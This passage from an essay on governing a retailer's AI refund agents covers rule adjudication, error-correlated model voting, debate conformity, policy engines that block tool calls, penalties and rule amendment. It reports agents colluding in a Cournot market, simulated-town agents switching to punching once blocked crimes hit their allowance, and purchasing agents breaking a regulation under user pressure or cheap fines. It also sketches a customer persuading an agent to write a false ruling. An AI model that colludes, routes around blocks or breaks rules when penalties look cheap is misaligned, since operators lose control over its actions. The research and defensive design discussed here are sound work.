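Both apply to a $250 heater, so they conflict. The program removes the conflict by curtailing one norm, for instance by adding x ≤ 200 to R11. A policy chosen in advance, such as giving priority to the higher or the later norm, determines which one it curtails.

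This method resolves clashes between two norms, but the voucher dispute involves only one. To use the method, the program would first need a statement of whether a voucher is a refund, which is the question in dispute. Once an adjudicator has answered that question, the retailer can put the answer into the payment system, and the program will apply it every time.

A person can rule on what the company wants, even if the company never decided and the text therefore can't settle it. *Community Governance Constitution* (2026), a file that Schneider wrote for the governance bot, gives a human administrator the authority to interpret the rules and has the bot record decisions and the reasons for them. The drawback is the workload. If 1% of the retailer's 1,000 daily refunds were disputed and each dispute took six minutes, one person would spend an hour a day on them. At 5%, it would take five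 hours, and the person would probably start to rush the rulings.

A person should settle the voucher question, because it is new and the answer will affect thousands of payments. The returns manager rules that the voucher counts, because a voucher costs the company money and Rule 4 is there to get large payouts checked. The ruling settles only what the rule means. A reviewer still has to decide whether to approve $230 for this customer, and the payment system releases the voucher when the reviewer approves it.

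### What a vote is worth

A vote among models looks like a cheap substitute for a person. Suppose that three judges are each right 80% of the time and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are. If p is the chance that one judge is right, the chance of a correct majority is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

A majority vote of three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time is right 89.6% of the time. If the judges are copies that share every error, they always vote together and accuracy stays at 80%. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that most judges get wrong. For example, when three independent judges are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. Disputes that reach an adjudicator are likely to include some of these questions, because those disputes arise where a rule's wording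 misleads.

The benefit therefore depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. A standard formula converts a panel of n judges into an effective number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model judged which response was better in 400 pairs from a general test and 300 from a safety test. On the general test ρ was 0.56, so the three judges were worth about 1.4 independent ones. All three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a larger panel of older models from seven families. The models decided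 whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct.

| Panel and task | Average judge | Majority if errors were independent | Actual majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, 3 judges, general test | 92% | 98% | 93.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, 3 judges, safety test | 71% | 80% | 68.0% |
| Kohli, 9 judges, sentence pairs | 68% | 94% | 72.0% |

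For the three-judge panels, the figures for independent judges come from the formula above, assuming each judge has the panel's average accuracy. Kohli's figure comes from a simulation that allows for some items being harder than others. On the safety test, the majority vote did worse than the average judge. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel (71.8%). On two further sets of sentence pairs, the best judge did clearly better than the panel.

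Using models from two vendors does not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did more accurate models. Among the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own models. Frontier models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models (0.07), but a mixed panel of 11 judges was right 91.5% of the time on the general test, slightly less often than the three frontier judges alone.

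None of these panels interpreted a company's rules. Kohli's task is the closest, because the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, which is a little like deciding whether an $80 voucher falls under "refunds". Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering did not help on that task and made their errors more alike.

A vote may be most useful for showing when the judges disagree. In Kohli's main test, the panel was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of the time when any dissented. The retailer could let a unanimous panel settle small disputes and send every split vote to a person. It would have to accept some errors, since about one in eleven unanimous rulings in Kohli's test was wrong.

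Mason suggests a similar stopping rule for a future experiment. An adjudicating system would treat a case as persistently indeterminate once its measured uncertainty had stayed high for a minimum number of passes and had almost stopped changing. Mason has not tested the rule, but it would keep the retailer from paying for another round of model opinions on a question only a manager can answer.

### Why the judges should vote before they talk

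Letting the judges discuss a case first may improve their decisions slightly, but it can also make them more likely to agree on a wrong answer. Batra and colleagues tested three small models, using groups of three copies of the same model. In the control, the copies reconsidered the question for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. Debate improved on a simple vote by about one percentage point for two of the models, and the gain for the third was too small to be sure of. However, debating groups became unanimous on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than the control groups.

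After twelve rounds of debate on questions that had at first divided the agents, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the control groups. Three debating agents were then equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent judges. In many cases, the agents seem to have decided before they wrote their arguments. When the researchers stopped one model after it had read the others' answers but before it had written any reasoning, 65% of its changes of mind were already fixed.

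*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) distinguishes conforming to a correct majority from conforming to a wrong one. In ordinary debates between copies of a small Qwen model, agents in the minority gave way to a wrong majority in 22.5% to 51.4% of cases when they were right, depending on the test, and to a correct majority in 65% to 79% when they were wrong. So debate does correct errors when most of the group starts out right. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) likewise found that helpful changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones when at least one other agent had the correct answer. There, showing agents each other's full reasoning used 57% more tokens than showing only their positions, but the majority was right equally often either way.

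An agent that gives way may also not have changed its reading of the rule. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models after they had abandoned a correct answer to join the majority, and found that three still represented the premise behind their original answer. When one small model could not see its earlier answer, it gave in 89% of the time instead of 8%.

These experiments on debate used small models or general questions, so the figures may not carry over to the retailer's agents, but the precaution is easy to take. Each judge should read the case in a separate session, and a program should record its answer before the judge sees any others. The referral should also leave out which agent, or which vendor's model, proposed each reading. The refund agent's past success has no bearing on what "refund" means, but Batra and colleagues found that a stated track record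 made all three models more likely to adopt an answer.

### Publishing the ruling

The returns manager's decision is of little use if only the two agents in the dispute receive it. The retailer therefore adds it to a ruling log:

*Ruling 7 (10 February 2026), on Rule 4, version 1. Facts: a $150 refund and an $80 voucher for the same damaged item. Question: does the voucher count towards the $200 limit? Ruling: yes. Reason: Rule 4 is there to get large payouts checked, and a voucher costs the company money. Not decided: free replacements. Decided by: the returns manager.*

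The log gives the fleet a form of precedent. In their study of statutory interpretation, He and colleagues explain that *stare decisis* requires American judges to follow earlier rulings, which makes the law more predictable and limits how judges can interpret it. Suppose an agent later wants to give a customer a $120 refund and $90 in store credit. Store credit isn't a voucher, but the reason in Ruling 7 applies equally to it, so the agent asks for approval. Another agent wants to send a free $300 replacement. It finds that the manager left this question open, so it refers the question for a ruling.

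The log also needs a rank. A ruling that reaches an agent as a search result or as another agent's message would otherwise count for less than any rule, so the rulebook has to settle this:

*R3. A ruling in the log has the same rank as the rule it interprets, until that rule changes. Only the adjudicator may add a ruling.*

Restricting who can write to the log matters because a false entry would influence every later case. Without this restriction, a customer who persuaded one agent to record that "loyal shoppers may have $500" would change the company's policy.

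Even a genuine log can contain a wrong ruling. If Ruling 7 is wrong, the fleet will repeat the mistake consistently, and a hundred later decisions will seem to confirm it even though they all copied one entry. How often agents have followed a ruling is therefore not evidence that it is right. Agents may also apply a ruling to cases that differ from the one it settled, for example by counting a birthday voucher that has nothing to do with the order. Recording the facts and the open questions makes this less likely, but the retailer would have to test how well its models stay within those limits.

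The log also shows the harm from lenient rulings more readily than the harm from strict ones. Ghoroghi points out that when a verifier wrongly permits a command, the sensors will show the damage, but when it wrongly refuses one, the command never runs and nobody can measure what it would have done. With refunds, similarly, fraud allowed by a lenient ruling appears as losses in the accounts, but an honest customer who is refused a voucher may just shop elsewhere. A manager who judged rulings only by their recorded results would keep making them stricter. Ghoroghi suggests judging claims of wrongful refusal on other evidence, such as a simulation of the refused command and the results of permitted cases close to the limit. The retailer could have reviewers reopen a random sample of refused vouchers each month and approve those that were wrongly refused.

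Old rulings can also mislead agents when a rule changes. If the limit falls to $100, Ruling 7's conclusion that vouchers count still holds, but its mention of $200 could lead an agent to use the wrong limit. Each entry should name the version of the rule it interprets, and whoever amends the rule should confirm, correct or withdraw every ruling on it. A log with hundreds of entries is too long to put in every prompt, so agents should search it by rule number, although they will then miss relevant rulings filed under a different rule.

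### When the question comes back

A ruling is quicker to make than an amendment, but it leaves the misleading word in place. Every new agent still reads "refunds" first and then has to find Ruling 7. The retailer could require the adjudicator to propose an amendment after the third dispute over the same wording, or after the first if a mistake would be expensive.

Suppose the voucher case comes up in February, followed by the store credit case and then an order with two $150 refunds. The returns manager then proposes the redrafted R4, which settles all three. The cases join the retailer's test set, with their rulings as the recorded answers. A model can suggest wordings, as the small model did for He and colleagues, but agents from both vendors must reach the recorded answers when tested.

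If the retailer uses a panel of models for this test, it should count cases, not votes. Ten judges reading 100 cases produce 1,000 votes, but votes on the same case are not independent evidence. Hossain and colleagues compared good and bad responses in this way. In up to 28% of their samples, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, while a test that counted each case once did not.

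The adjudicator should not be able to make the change by ruling alone. Deciding that a voucher counts as a refund is interpretation, because the first wording left the question open. A ruling that the limit is $250 would contradict the text, so the returns manager would have to propose the new limit as an amendment, like anyone else. When the redrafted R4 takes effect, the retailer marks Ruling 7 as superseded. The payment system can then add up refunds, vouchers and store credit itself, and the $230 case no longer needs an adjudicator.

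## Making agents keep the rules

The redrafted R4 leaves little doubt about what it requires, but an agent can understand a rule and still break it. The retailer can put the rule in the prompt and ask the agent to follow it, block any payment that breaks it (regimentation), or let the payment through and penalise the breach later.

Asking an agent to follow a rule works if the agent reads the rule and nothing else in its context influences it more. Blocking violations requires a program that controls every way of producing the forbidden result and has the information to recognise an attempt in time to stop it. A penalty works only if someone detects the violation and traces it to the right agent, and the agent loses something that affects what it does next.

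### Checking an action before it runs

The program that carries out a model's tool calls can inspect each one first. According to Anthropic, an administrator of Claude Code can list forbidden tools, commands and file paths in a setting called `permissions.deny`. A developer can enforce a condition that a list cannot express, such as a limit on the total of several payments, by writing a PreToolUse hook, which runs before a tool call and can stop it.

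A policy engine is a separate program that does the same job for any kind of agent. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a system of this type, writes the check as a function:

D(tool, arguments, state, policy) = allow, prompt or deny.

"Prompt" means someone has to confirm the call. Suppose a refund agent requests an $80 voucher for an order. The state shows that the customer has already received $150 back on that order, and the policy requires approval above $200. The engine adds the two amounts, finds no approval and sends the request to a reviewer.

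The check works only if the engine has a record of the first payment. *Sapien* (2026) describes an engine that records each completed call and uses that record to judge the next one. When it refuses a call, its message identifies which argument failed which test, so the agent can correct the request. If one subagent sends the refund and another sends the voucher, the engine needs a record of both. FORGE, the engine in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), can base a decision on what other agents have done. With an engine like that, R4 no longer depends on the orchestrator adding up the amounts before it delegates.

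Ghoroghi points out that when requests share a limit, each permitted request leaves less room for later ones, so checking them one at a time favors whoever asks first. If the voucher goes through before the refund, the engine will hold the $150 that the retailer plainly owes the customer. The retailer could avoid this by requiring the agent to list everything it means to give in a single request.

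Agents may also look for ways around a block. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) simulated a town of ten agents running on a Grok model, with four tools for committing crimes. When software blocked all four tools, no crime occurred in any of eight runs. But in a run that allowed a limited number of each crime, the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching. A refund agent that cannot pay out $300 might similarly send a free $300 replacement, which R4's definition of compensation doesn't cover.

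### What code leaves out

Most written rules are hard to turn into code. In one earlier project, researchers wrote code for only 23 of the 88 rules in a policy for agents that handle medical records. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a language model translate the same policy into Cedar, a language for access rules. A program checked the translation for errors and contradictions, and another model compared its meaning with the original. When they replayed recorded runs, the resulting rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record.

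That figure is less reassuring than it looks because most of those runs came from ordinary tasks, not attacks. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before any change. The agents may have skipped those steps, or the code may have been stricter than the policy. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how much useful work the agents could still do, but they warn that when rules are too narrow, developers turn the protection off altogether.

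The engine could refuse tool calls but could not control what an agent said. R9 requires refund agents to pass suspicious cases to a reviewer "without accusing the customer". Code can hold the refund, but the instruction not to accuse the customer has to stay in the prompt.

The agent's tools also affect how precisely code can express a rule. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading copies of a data file. If the agent copies and writes files through separate tools, the engine can follow the data from one file to the next. If the agent instead has one tool that runs any command, the engine can check only the text of the command, and the policy can only approximate the rule. The retailer should therefore give its refund agents a narrow tool, such as "pay this amount on this order", and no general access to the payments database.

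When a rule depends on judgement, a model can help apply it. In *ActGov* (2026), a model only extracts facts about a proposed call, such as where a value came from, and fixed rules decide whether the call runs. *Think Before You Act* (2026) gives the model the larger role of judging whether the call complies with the policy, while code checks the facts. For R9, the retailer could have a model judge only whether the customer's account of events has changed, and have a program hold the refund if it has.

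### The Cournot experiment

Some rules forbid a pattern of behaviour in which no single act is wrong, so there is no individual act to block. Collusion is an example. In the Cournot market where Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written ban on collusion with an enforced one, a firm may normally produce whatever quantities it likes.

Two firms, each run by a language model, made the same two products and chose how much of each to produce in every round. Each firm's prompt contained an instruction to maximise its long-run profit, up to 30 past rounds of prices, quantities and profits, and the firm's own notes. The firms could not send each other messages, but each could still specialise in one product and leave the other to its rival.

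The researchers measured how unevenly each firm split its output between the products, and how much one firm dominated each product. To measure dominance, they added the squares of the firms' market shares, which gives 0.5 for an even split and 0.82 if one firm has 90%. They compared both measures with the levels competing firms would reach in equilibrium, and placed each run in a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

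The written ban prohibited colluding, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that the firms' decisions might be monitored. The researchers ran each combination of models 15 times each without rules, with the ban and with enforcement.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
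| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mean tier: both firms Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Mean tier: both GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Mean tier: both Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| Mean tier: GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Mean tier: Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Mean tier: Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

The small drop in severe collusion under the written ban could easily be due to chance. The ban seems to have helped when both firms ran on Grok, but collusion was worse with the ban when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six combinations. If each combination counts as one observation, p is 0.031, the lowest value possible for the test with six observations.

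The sanctions increased in steps. A firm that showed signs of collusion first got a warning, which cost nothing. If the signs continued, it paid a fine of 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum of $200. The last step was suspension, which barred the firm from producing anything. Warnings expired after a time, and by behaving well for two rounds, a fined firm could earn credits that reduced its penalty. Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

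It is less clear that the fines caused the improvement. Under enforcement, each firm's prompt included a notice every round with its current status, any penalties and advice on how to recover, including "Diversify across commodities". The written ban was also in the prompt every round, so repetition alone cannot explain the difference. But the notices were based on what the firm had just done and included advice on what to do instead. No firm received only notices or only fines. The researchers varied parts of the system, such as how prominent the fines were, while choosing its settings, but they do not report those results.

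The advice also matched the measure of success, so a firm that diversified would move to a lower tier even if both firms kept prices high by making less of everything, since equal cuts leave output evenly divided. Average total profit fell from 79,829 to 66,815, which is consistent with less collusion, but the fines may account for part of the drop.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested an adapted version of the ladder in a market where 18 agents bartered goods and could cheat each other. Over 200 rounds, the honest agents earned an average of 1,288 points with the ladder and 1,209 with no mechanism. They earned the most, 1,556, when agents could hand a trade to a mediator, which made cheating impossible if both sides used it. Each version was run only once, so the ladder's small gain may be chance. The mediator's larger gain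 supports preventing cheating where possible.

### When asking is enough

The Cournot ban conflicted with the firms' goal of making money. Agents can closely follow written instructions that don't conflict with their goals, as the coding agents did with uv.

Agents sometimes follow a written rule even when it conflicts with their goal. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, but a state regulation in the prompt required a supplier with an environmental certificate, and the cheapest of those charged $5,200. When the prompt stated the regulation as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models chose a certified supplier every time. The other two did so in 96% and 83% of trials.

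The purchasing rule may have worked better than the Cournot ban because it was easier to apply. Agents only had to check whether a supplier had the certificate, while a firm under the Cournot ban had to recognise that its own profitable plan, made without any contact with its rival, amounted to dividing the market. If that explanation is right, some rules that seem to need penalties need clearer wording instead.

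Pressure from a user can undo this compliance. In a harder version, the prompt mentioned the regulation without telling the model to follow it and described enforcement as weak. When an employee cited an urgent deadline, each of the 12 models followed the regulation in 9% of trials or fewer. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked restored full compliance in only one model. Refund agents will face customers whose flights leave in an hour, so R4 needs the check in the payment system even if agents follow the rule in every test without such pressure.

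### How large a penalty has to be

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which a penalty deters an agent that cares only about profit:

pS ≥ Δπ.

Here Δπ is the extra profit from breaking the rule, p is the probability that the breach leads to a penalty, and S is the expected loss from that penalty. Suppose the retailer scores its refund agents on speed, and an agent gains 2 points by skipping a review. If the retailer catches one skipped review in ten, 0.1 × S must be at least 2, so the penalty must be at least 20 points. At exactly 20, the agent breaks even on average, so the retailer would want a slightly higher penalty. The minimum would be 4 points if the retailer caught half of the breaches and 200 if it caught one in a hundred.

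The retailer could also reduce what an agent gains by skipping the review. If it stopped the clock while a case waited for a reviewer, the agent would gain nothing by skipping, so the retailer wouldn't need a penalty. This may be the easiest fix, because the retailer created the conflict when it chose how to score its agents.

Detection is often the weak point in enforcement. In the simulated town, an agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating someone and lost 210 if a report against it was proven. Victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so even when a signed record made proof certain, the expected penalty was about 69 points (0.33 × 210), less than the gain. They would have had to report more than 38% of crimes for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. Recording every action without acting on the record had no meaningful effect on crime.

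The condition also assumes that the agent is weighing costs and benefits, and mentioning a penalty can prompt it to do so. When Okamoto and colleagues added to the commanding version of the rule that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%. Choosing the cheapest uncertified supplier saved the same amount as the fine, so breaking the rule saved money on average if there was any chance of escaping an audit. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, Gemini's compliance returned to 100%. Five of the 12 models complied every time even with the small fine. Each setting had at most 25 trials, so the smaller drops are weak evidence.

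People can react in the same way. Okamoto and colleagues cite a study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which day-care centres introduced a fine for late pick-ups and more parents came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. The retailer should not write "Skipping a review costs 5 points" into R4. The rule's current "or else", that the payment system will reject the payment, is safer because the agent gains nothing by skipping the review.

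### Ostrom's ladder and the agents' stake

The sanction ladder resembles what Ostrom found in *Governing the Commons*. The communities that lasted usually watched for breaches and punished serious or repeated ones more heavily. First penalties were often surprisingly small. The monitors used the shared resource themselves or answered to those who did. On some irrigation canals, farmers took water in turn, so the next farmer in line could easily watch the current one.

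Many of those first penalties would fail the test pS ≥ Δπ. They worked because even a small fine reminded the offender of the rule and showed everyone else that somebody was watching, and because the offender had to go on living among neighbours who knew about it. An agent may have none of these reasons to take a small fine seriously, and the results for Gemini and Gemma suggest that some agents will accept the fine if they gain more by breaking the rule. The retailer can keep a warning without a penalty as the first step, since it gives an agent the chance to correct a mistake, but it should not rely on small penalties after that.

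Punishment by peers also seems to work less well among AI agents than among people. When Ng and Shen let agents spend their own points to punish cheats, the honest agents earned 685 points, the lowest total of the eight versions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) likewise found that a punishment stage, which helps people cooperate, brought no gain among language models of any size tested. In the simulated town, offenders also attacked the agents that had reported them.

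Monitoring is more promising if the retailer uses programs and reviewers rather than relying on volunteers. In the purchasing experiment, 96% of the agents that broke the regulation mentioned it in their stated reasoning, so a program reading that reasoning would find most breaches. Asking the neutral question "can you double-check that?" often led agents that had broken the rule to correct themselves, while agents that had complied usually kept their answer. The retailer could ask this automatically before a refund agent closes a case that might fall under R9.

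Ten models obeyed a rule that left them worse off, even though no penalty was attached. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that governance must depend on formal penalties alone because nobody can assume that agents have moral commitments or care about their reputation. But the argument does identify a real difficulty with penalties. Ghoroghi notes that sanctions "bite only insofar as agents value what the institution controls", and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that agents enter a market "with no reputation to lose". A Cournot firm had a running profit to protect and notes that carried over from round to round, but a refund agent's session ends with the case, and the next session starts with no memory of a fine.

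Even an agent that remembers its penalties may not respond to them. Anchor, an agent in the simulated town, had a profile that included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". In the study where reporting was easiest, Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and a sanctioned agent typically committed its next crime one hour of game time later. The other nine agents may have responded. In an earlier study with five runs of each version, they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 when penalties depended on witnesses and 9 when proof was certain. Hyland-Wood and colleagues could not separate the effect of certain proof from that of telling the agents about it. They also helped design the software that did the blocking, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

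A consequence can still work if it applies to something that outlasts the session. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that when an agent breaks a rule, those who deal with it should restrict what it may do, in proportion to the breach, and restore its standing once it has put things right. The retailer could keep such a record for each configuration (a model with its prompt and tools). After three unapproved payments, every agent with that configuration might lose the power to issue vouchers until the configuration passes a set of test cases. This limits the damage whether or not it deters the agents, because in practice it is a form of blocking. It also gives the team that maintains the configuration a reason to find the fault. However, it also restricts agents that did nothing wrong, and their customers will wait longer for a voucher.

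## Deciding who may change the rules and how

Checks and penalties can enforce R4 as it stands, but the retailer now wants to change it. After a run of false damage claims for between $100 and $200, the returns manager thinks the limit should fall from $200 to $100. The rulebook is a text file, so anyone who can edit it could make that change in seconds, or raise the limit to $10,000. The retailer has to decide who may amend each rule and which rules to entrench by making them harder to amend.

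### Rules about changing rules

*Governing the Commons*, by Ostrom, sorts a community's rules into three levels. Operational rules cover daily conduct, such as how much water each farmer may take. Collective-choice rules set out how the community picks and changes its operational rules. Constitutional-choice rules determine who may make the collective-choice rules and how. R4 is operational. A rule letting the finance manager change R4's limit would be a collective-choice rule, and a rule about who may alter the finance manager's powers would be constitutional. People who change a rule at one level treat the rules above it as fixed for the time being. The higher rules are also harder to change, which helps everyone know what to expect.

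Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012), in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, mapped these levels onto the protocols of an electronic institution. Agents following an everyday protocol can start a higher one to change it. The designer must specify when an agent may do this, who fills each role, and which features of the lower protocol can be changed. Pitt and colleagues implemented only two of the three levels, leaving out constitutional-choice rules.

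In one experiment, 100 simulated members drew on a common pool whose refill rate changed every 50 steps. They received their shares either by queue or by ration. When an outside authority chose between the two methods, most of the 100 institutions emptied their pool after about 140 steps, and about a fifth lasted more than twice as long. When the members chose by vote, all 100 institutions lasted the full 500 steps.

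This result gives little evidence about whether members or an outside authority should change the rules, because both followed the same process. The members typically voted for rations unless the pool was more than three-quarters full. They voted at every step, while the authority decided only once every 50 steps, so the experiment shows the value of changing a rule promptly. Voting and rule changes also used none of the members' resources, which Pitt and colleagues name as a limitation.

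### How hard each change should be

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock asked how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. They weighed two costs. External costs are what a person expects to lose from decisions that others take without that person's agreement. These fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero when everyone must. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. These rise with the number required, and steeply near unanimity, because each person can then hold out for a concession. If K people must agree, the best K is the one that minimises

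external cost(K) + decision cost(K).

Suppose four of the retailer's managers have a say in the rulebook, one each for returns, finance, security and legal affairs. The costs below are invented and given in thousands of dollars a year.

| Managers who must agree | Decision cost | External cost, refund limit | Total, refund limit | External cost, card-number ban | Total, card-number ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
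| 1 | 5 | 100 | 105 | 10,000 | 10,005 |
| 2 | 15 | 40 | **55** | 3,000 | 3,015 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 800 | 840 |
| 4 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 | **120** |

With these figures, two managers should be enough to change the refund limit, but all four should have to agree before anyone lifts the ban on agents seeing full card numbers. Buchanan and Tullock likewise concluded that a group should not use the same decision rule for everything.

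Their extreme case is a town where any resident can order street repairs at public expense. Each resident pays only a small part of the bill, so the town spends too much on streets. A rulebook that every department can edit has the same flaw. The furniture department gets happier customers from its $350 limit, while the whole company bears the losses. Even letting only one person edit the rulebook would be an improvement, just as a single road commissioner would cost the average taxpayer less.

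External costs reach zero only for the people whose agreement counts. The retailer's customers have no vote on the card-number ban, and all four managers could agree to something that harms them. Ghoroghi restates the criterion with such absent parties in mind. He also replaces expected costs with worst-case ones, because people often cannot agree on how likely each future is. A rule should be entrenched if

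worst-case cost to others of letting those present amend it > worst-case cost of the rigidity and delay.

In Ghoroghi's office block, the tenants' agent may raise the normal upper limit of 26°C by one degree for an event that pays compensation, and only has to log its consent. Changing the 28°C ceiling requires notice, the consent of every class of party and a person's signature. The ceiling protects occupants who have no part in the bargaining.

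The retailer can divide R4 in the same way. The finance manager may set the limit anywhere from $100 to $250, but the $250 cap and the need for a second check are entrenched. Four of the retailer's rules are then as follows.

| Rule | Worst case if it is easy to amend | Worst case if it is hard to amend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only the tests relevant to a change | Coding agents waste a few days' work | Agents follow outdated advice for weeks | Ordinary: a second developer approves |
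| R4's limit, between $100 and $250 | Some bad payments before the accounts show them | A fraud continues while managers discuss it | Ordinary: the finance manager approves |
| No agent sees a full card number | Thieves get the card details of thousands of customers | A useful new feature arrives late | Entrenched |
| R3, on who may add rulings to the log | Someone changes the meaning of any rule by adding a ruling | Disputes wait while the adjudicator is ill | Entrenched |

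How hard a rule should be to change depends on the damage a bad amendment could do as well as on the rule's level in Ostrom's scheme. The card-number ban is operational, since it concerns daily work, but it belongs with the entrenched rules because of that potential damage. The retailer has put this ban into code, so the amendment procedure must also cover changes to the program that removes the digits.

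Ghoroghi has not tested the criterion, and the result of applying it depends on which worst cases people are willing to consider. An entrenched rule can also turn out to be harmful, though an emergency power reduces that danger.

### Rules from a vote and rules from a search

The retailer's agents see far more cases than its managers do, so the retailer could let the agents vote on amendments. It could also have a program try many versions of a rulebook in simulation and keep the best. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) compared these approaches in 180 runs. Each run had six agents, all using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and an overseer that removed the weakest agent every ten turns. The agents in a run had either no rules, rules they voted on, or rules found by automated search.

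Groups that voted started with an empty rulebook. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, which needed a simple majority to pass. The search, from *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026), maintains three populations of ten rulebooks. A language model uses the record of a simulated run to rewrite the rules, mostly starting from rulebooks that have scored well. Every five rounds, the best fifth of each population moves to a neighbouring one. The search lasts up to 30 rounds, and the best rulebook then applies unchanged.

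Both papers score a society as

S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C,

where P is productivity, V is the share of agents that survive and C is conflict. In Kumar and colleagues' own experiment, agents on a small grid gathered materials for two building projects. The highest possible score was 0.6. The searched rulebook scored 0.556, against 0.332 for rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt and 0.249 for three rules telling agents to be helpful, harmless and honest. The searched rules were concrete, such as "deposit needed resources immediately". Agents that followed them spent 0.9% of their actions on communication, compared with 62.2% for those told to be helpful, harmless and honest. Two of the ten runs behind the 0.556 came from the search itself, which tends to select lucky runs, but all ten scored at least 0.55.

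Niranjani and colleagues used a similar grid, a trading game and a public goods game. In the public goods game, each agent gets ten tokens a round and can put some into a common pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. With six players, an agent gets back only a quarter of each token it contributes, but the group as a whole gains. An agent can also spend a token to take three from another. The researchers later repeated the game with multipliers of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.75, using the rulebook that the search had found for 1.5. Each figure below is the average score of ten runs.

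| Setting | No rules | Voted rules | Searched rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Repeat at 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| Repeat at 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Repeat at 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

Searched rules did best on the grid and in the original public goods game, where agents gain by acting together. In trading, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. When the public goods multiplier was 0.75, each token in the pool lost a quarter of its value. The searched rules still required agents to contribute all ten tokens, and came last.

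Niranjani and colleagues conclude that search suits a stable setting and that self-government copes better when incentives change. Their experiment supports only a narrower conclusion, that keeping a rulebook after conditions have changed is dangerous, whoever wrote it. Only the voted rules could change during play, and the voters knew the multiplier. Nobody ran a new search at a multiplier of 0.75, so the last row compares rules made for another game with rules made for this one.

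The scores can be compared fairly within a row but not between rows, because the benchmark for productivity shrinks with the multiplier. The main text describes productivity in the public goods game as use of the pool, but the appendix defines it as the agents' average wealth divided by what full contribution would have earned them. Only the appendix's definition fits the figures. If everyone contributes everything, this ratio is 0.75 at any multiplier, because the overseer removes some agents along the way. The score is then 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.333, or 0.475, which is almost exactly what the searched rules got each time. Their score stayed steady even at a multiplier of 0.75, where each surviving agent earned about 7.5 tokens a round when it could have kept ten.

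At a multiplier of 1.0, contributing neither creates nor destroys wealth, but voting still raised the score from 0.422 to 0.465. A better level of contribution cannot explain this gain, so the voters probably spent less on punishing each other, the only action in the game that destroys tokens. The paper lists that spending as zero, yet the groups without rules scored slightly lower than its formula gives for zero spending. The gain at 1.0 weakens the explanation that voters did better by fitting their rules to the incentives.

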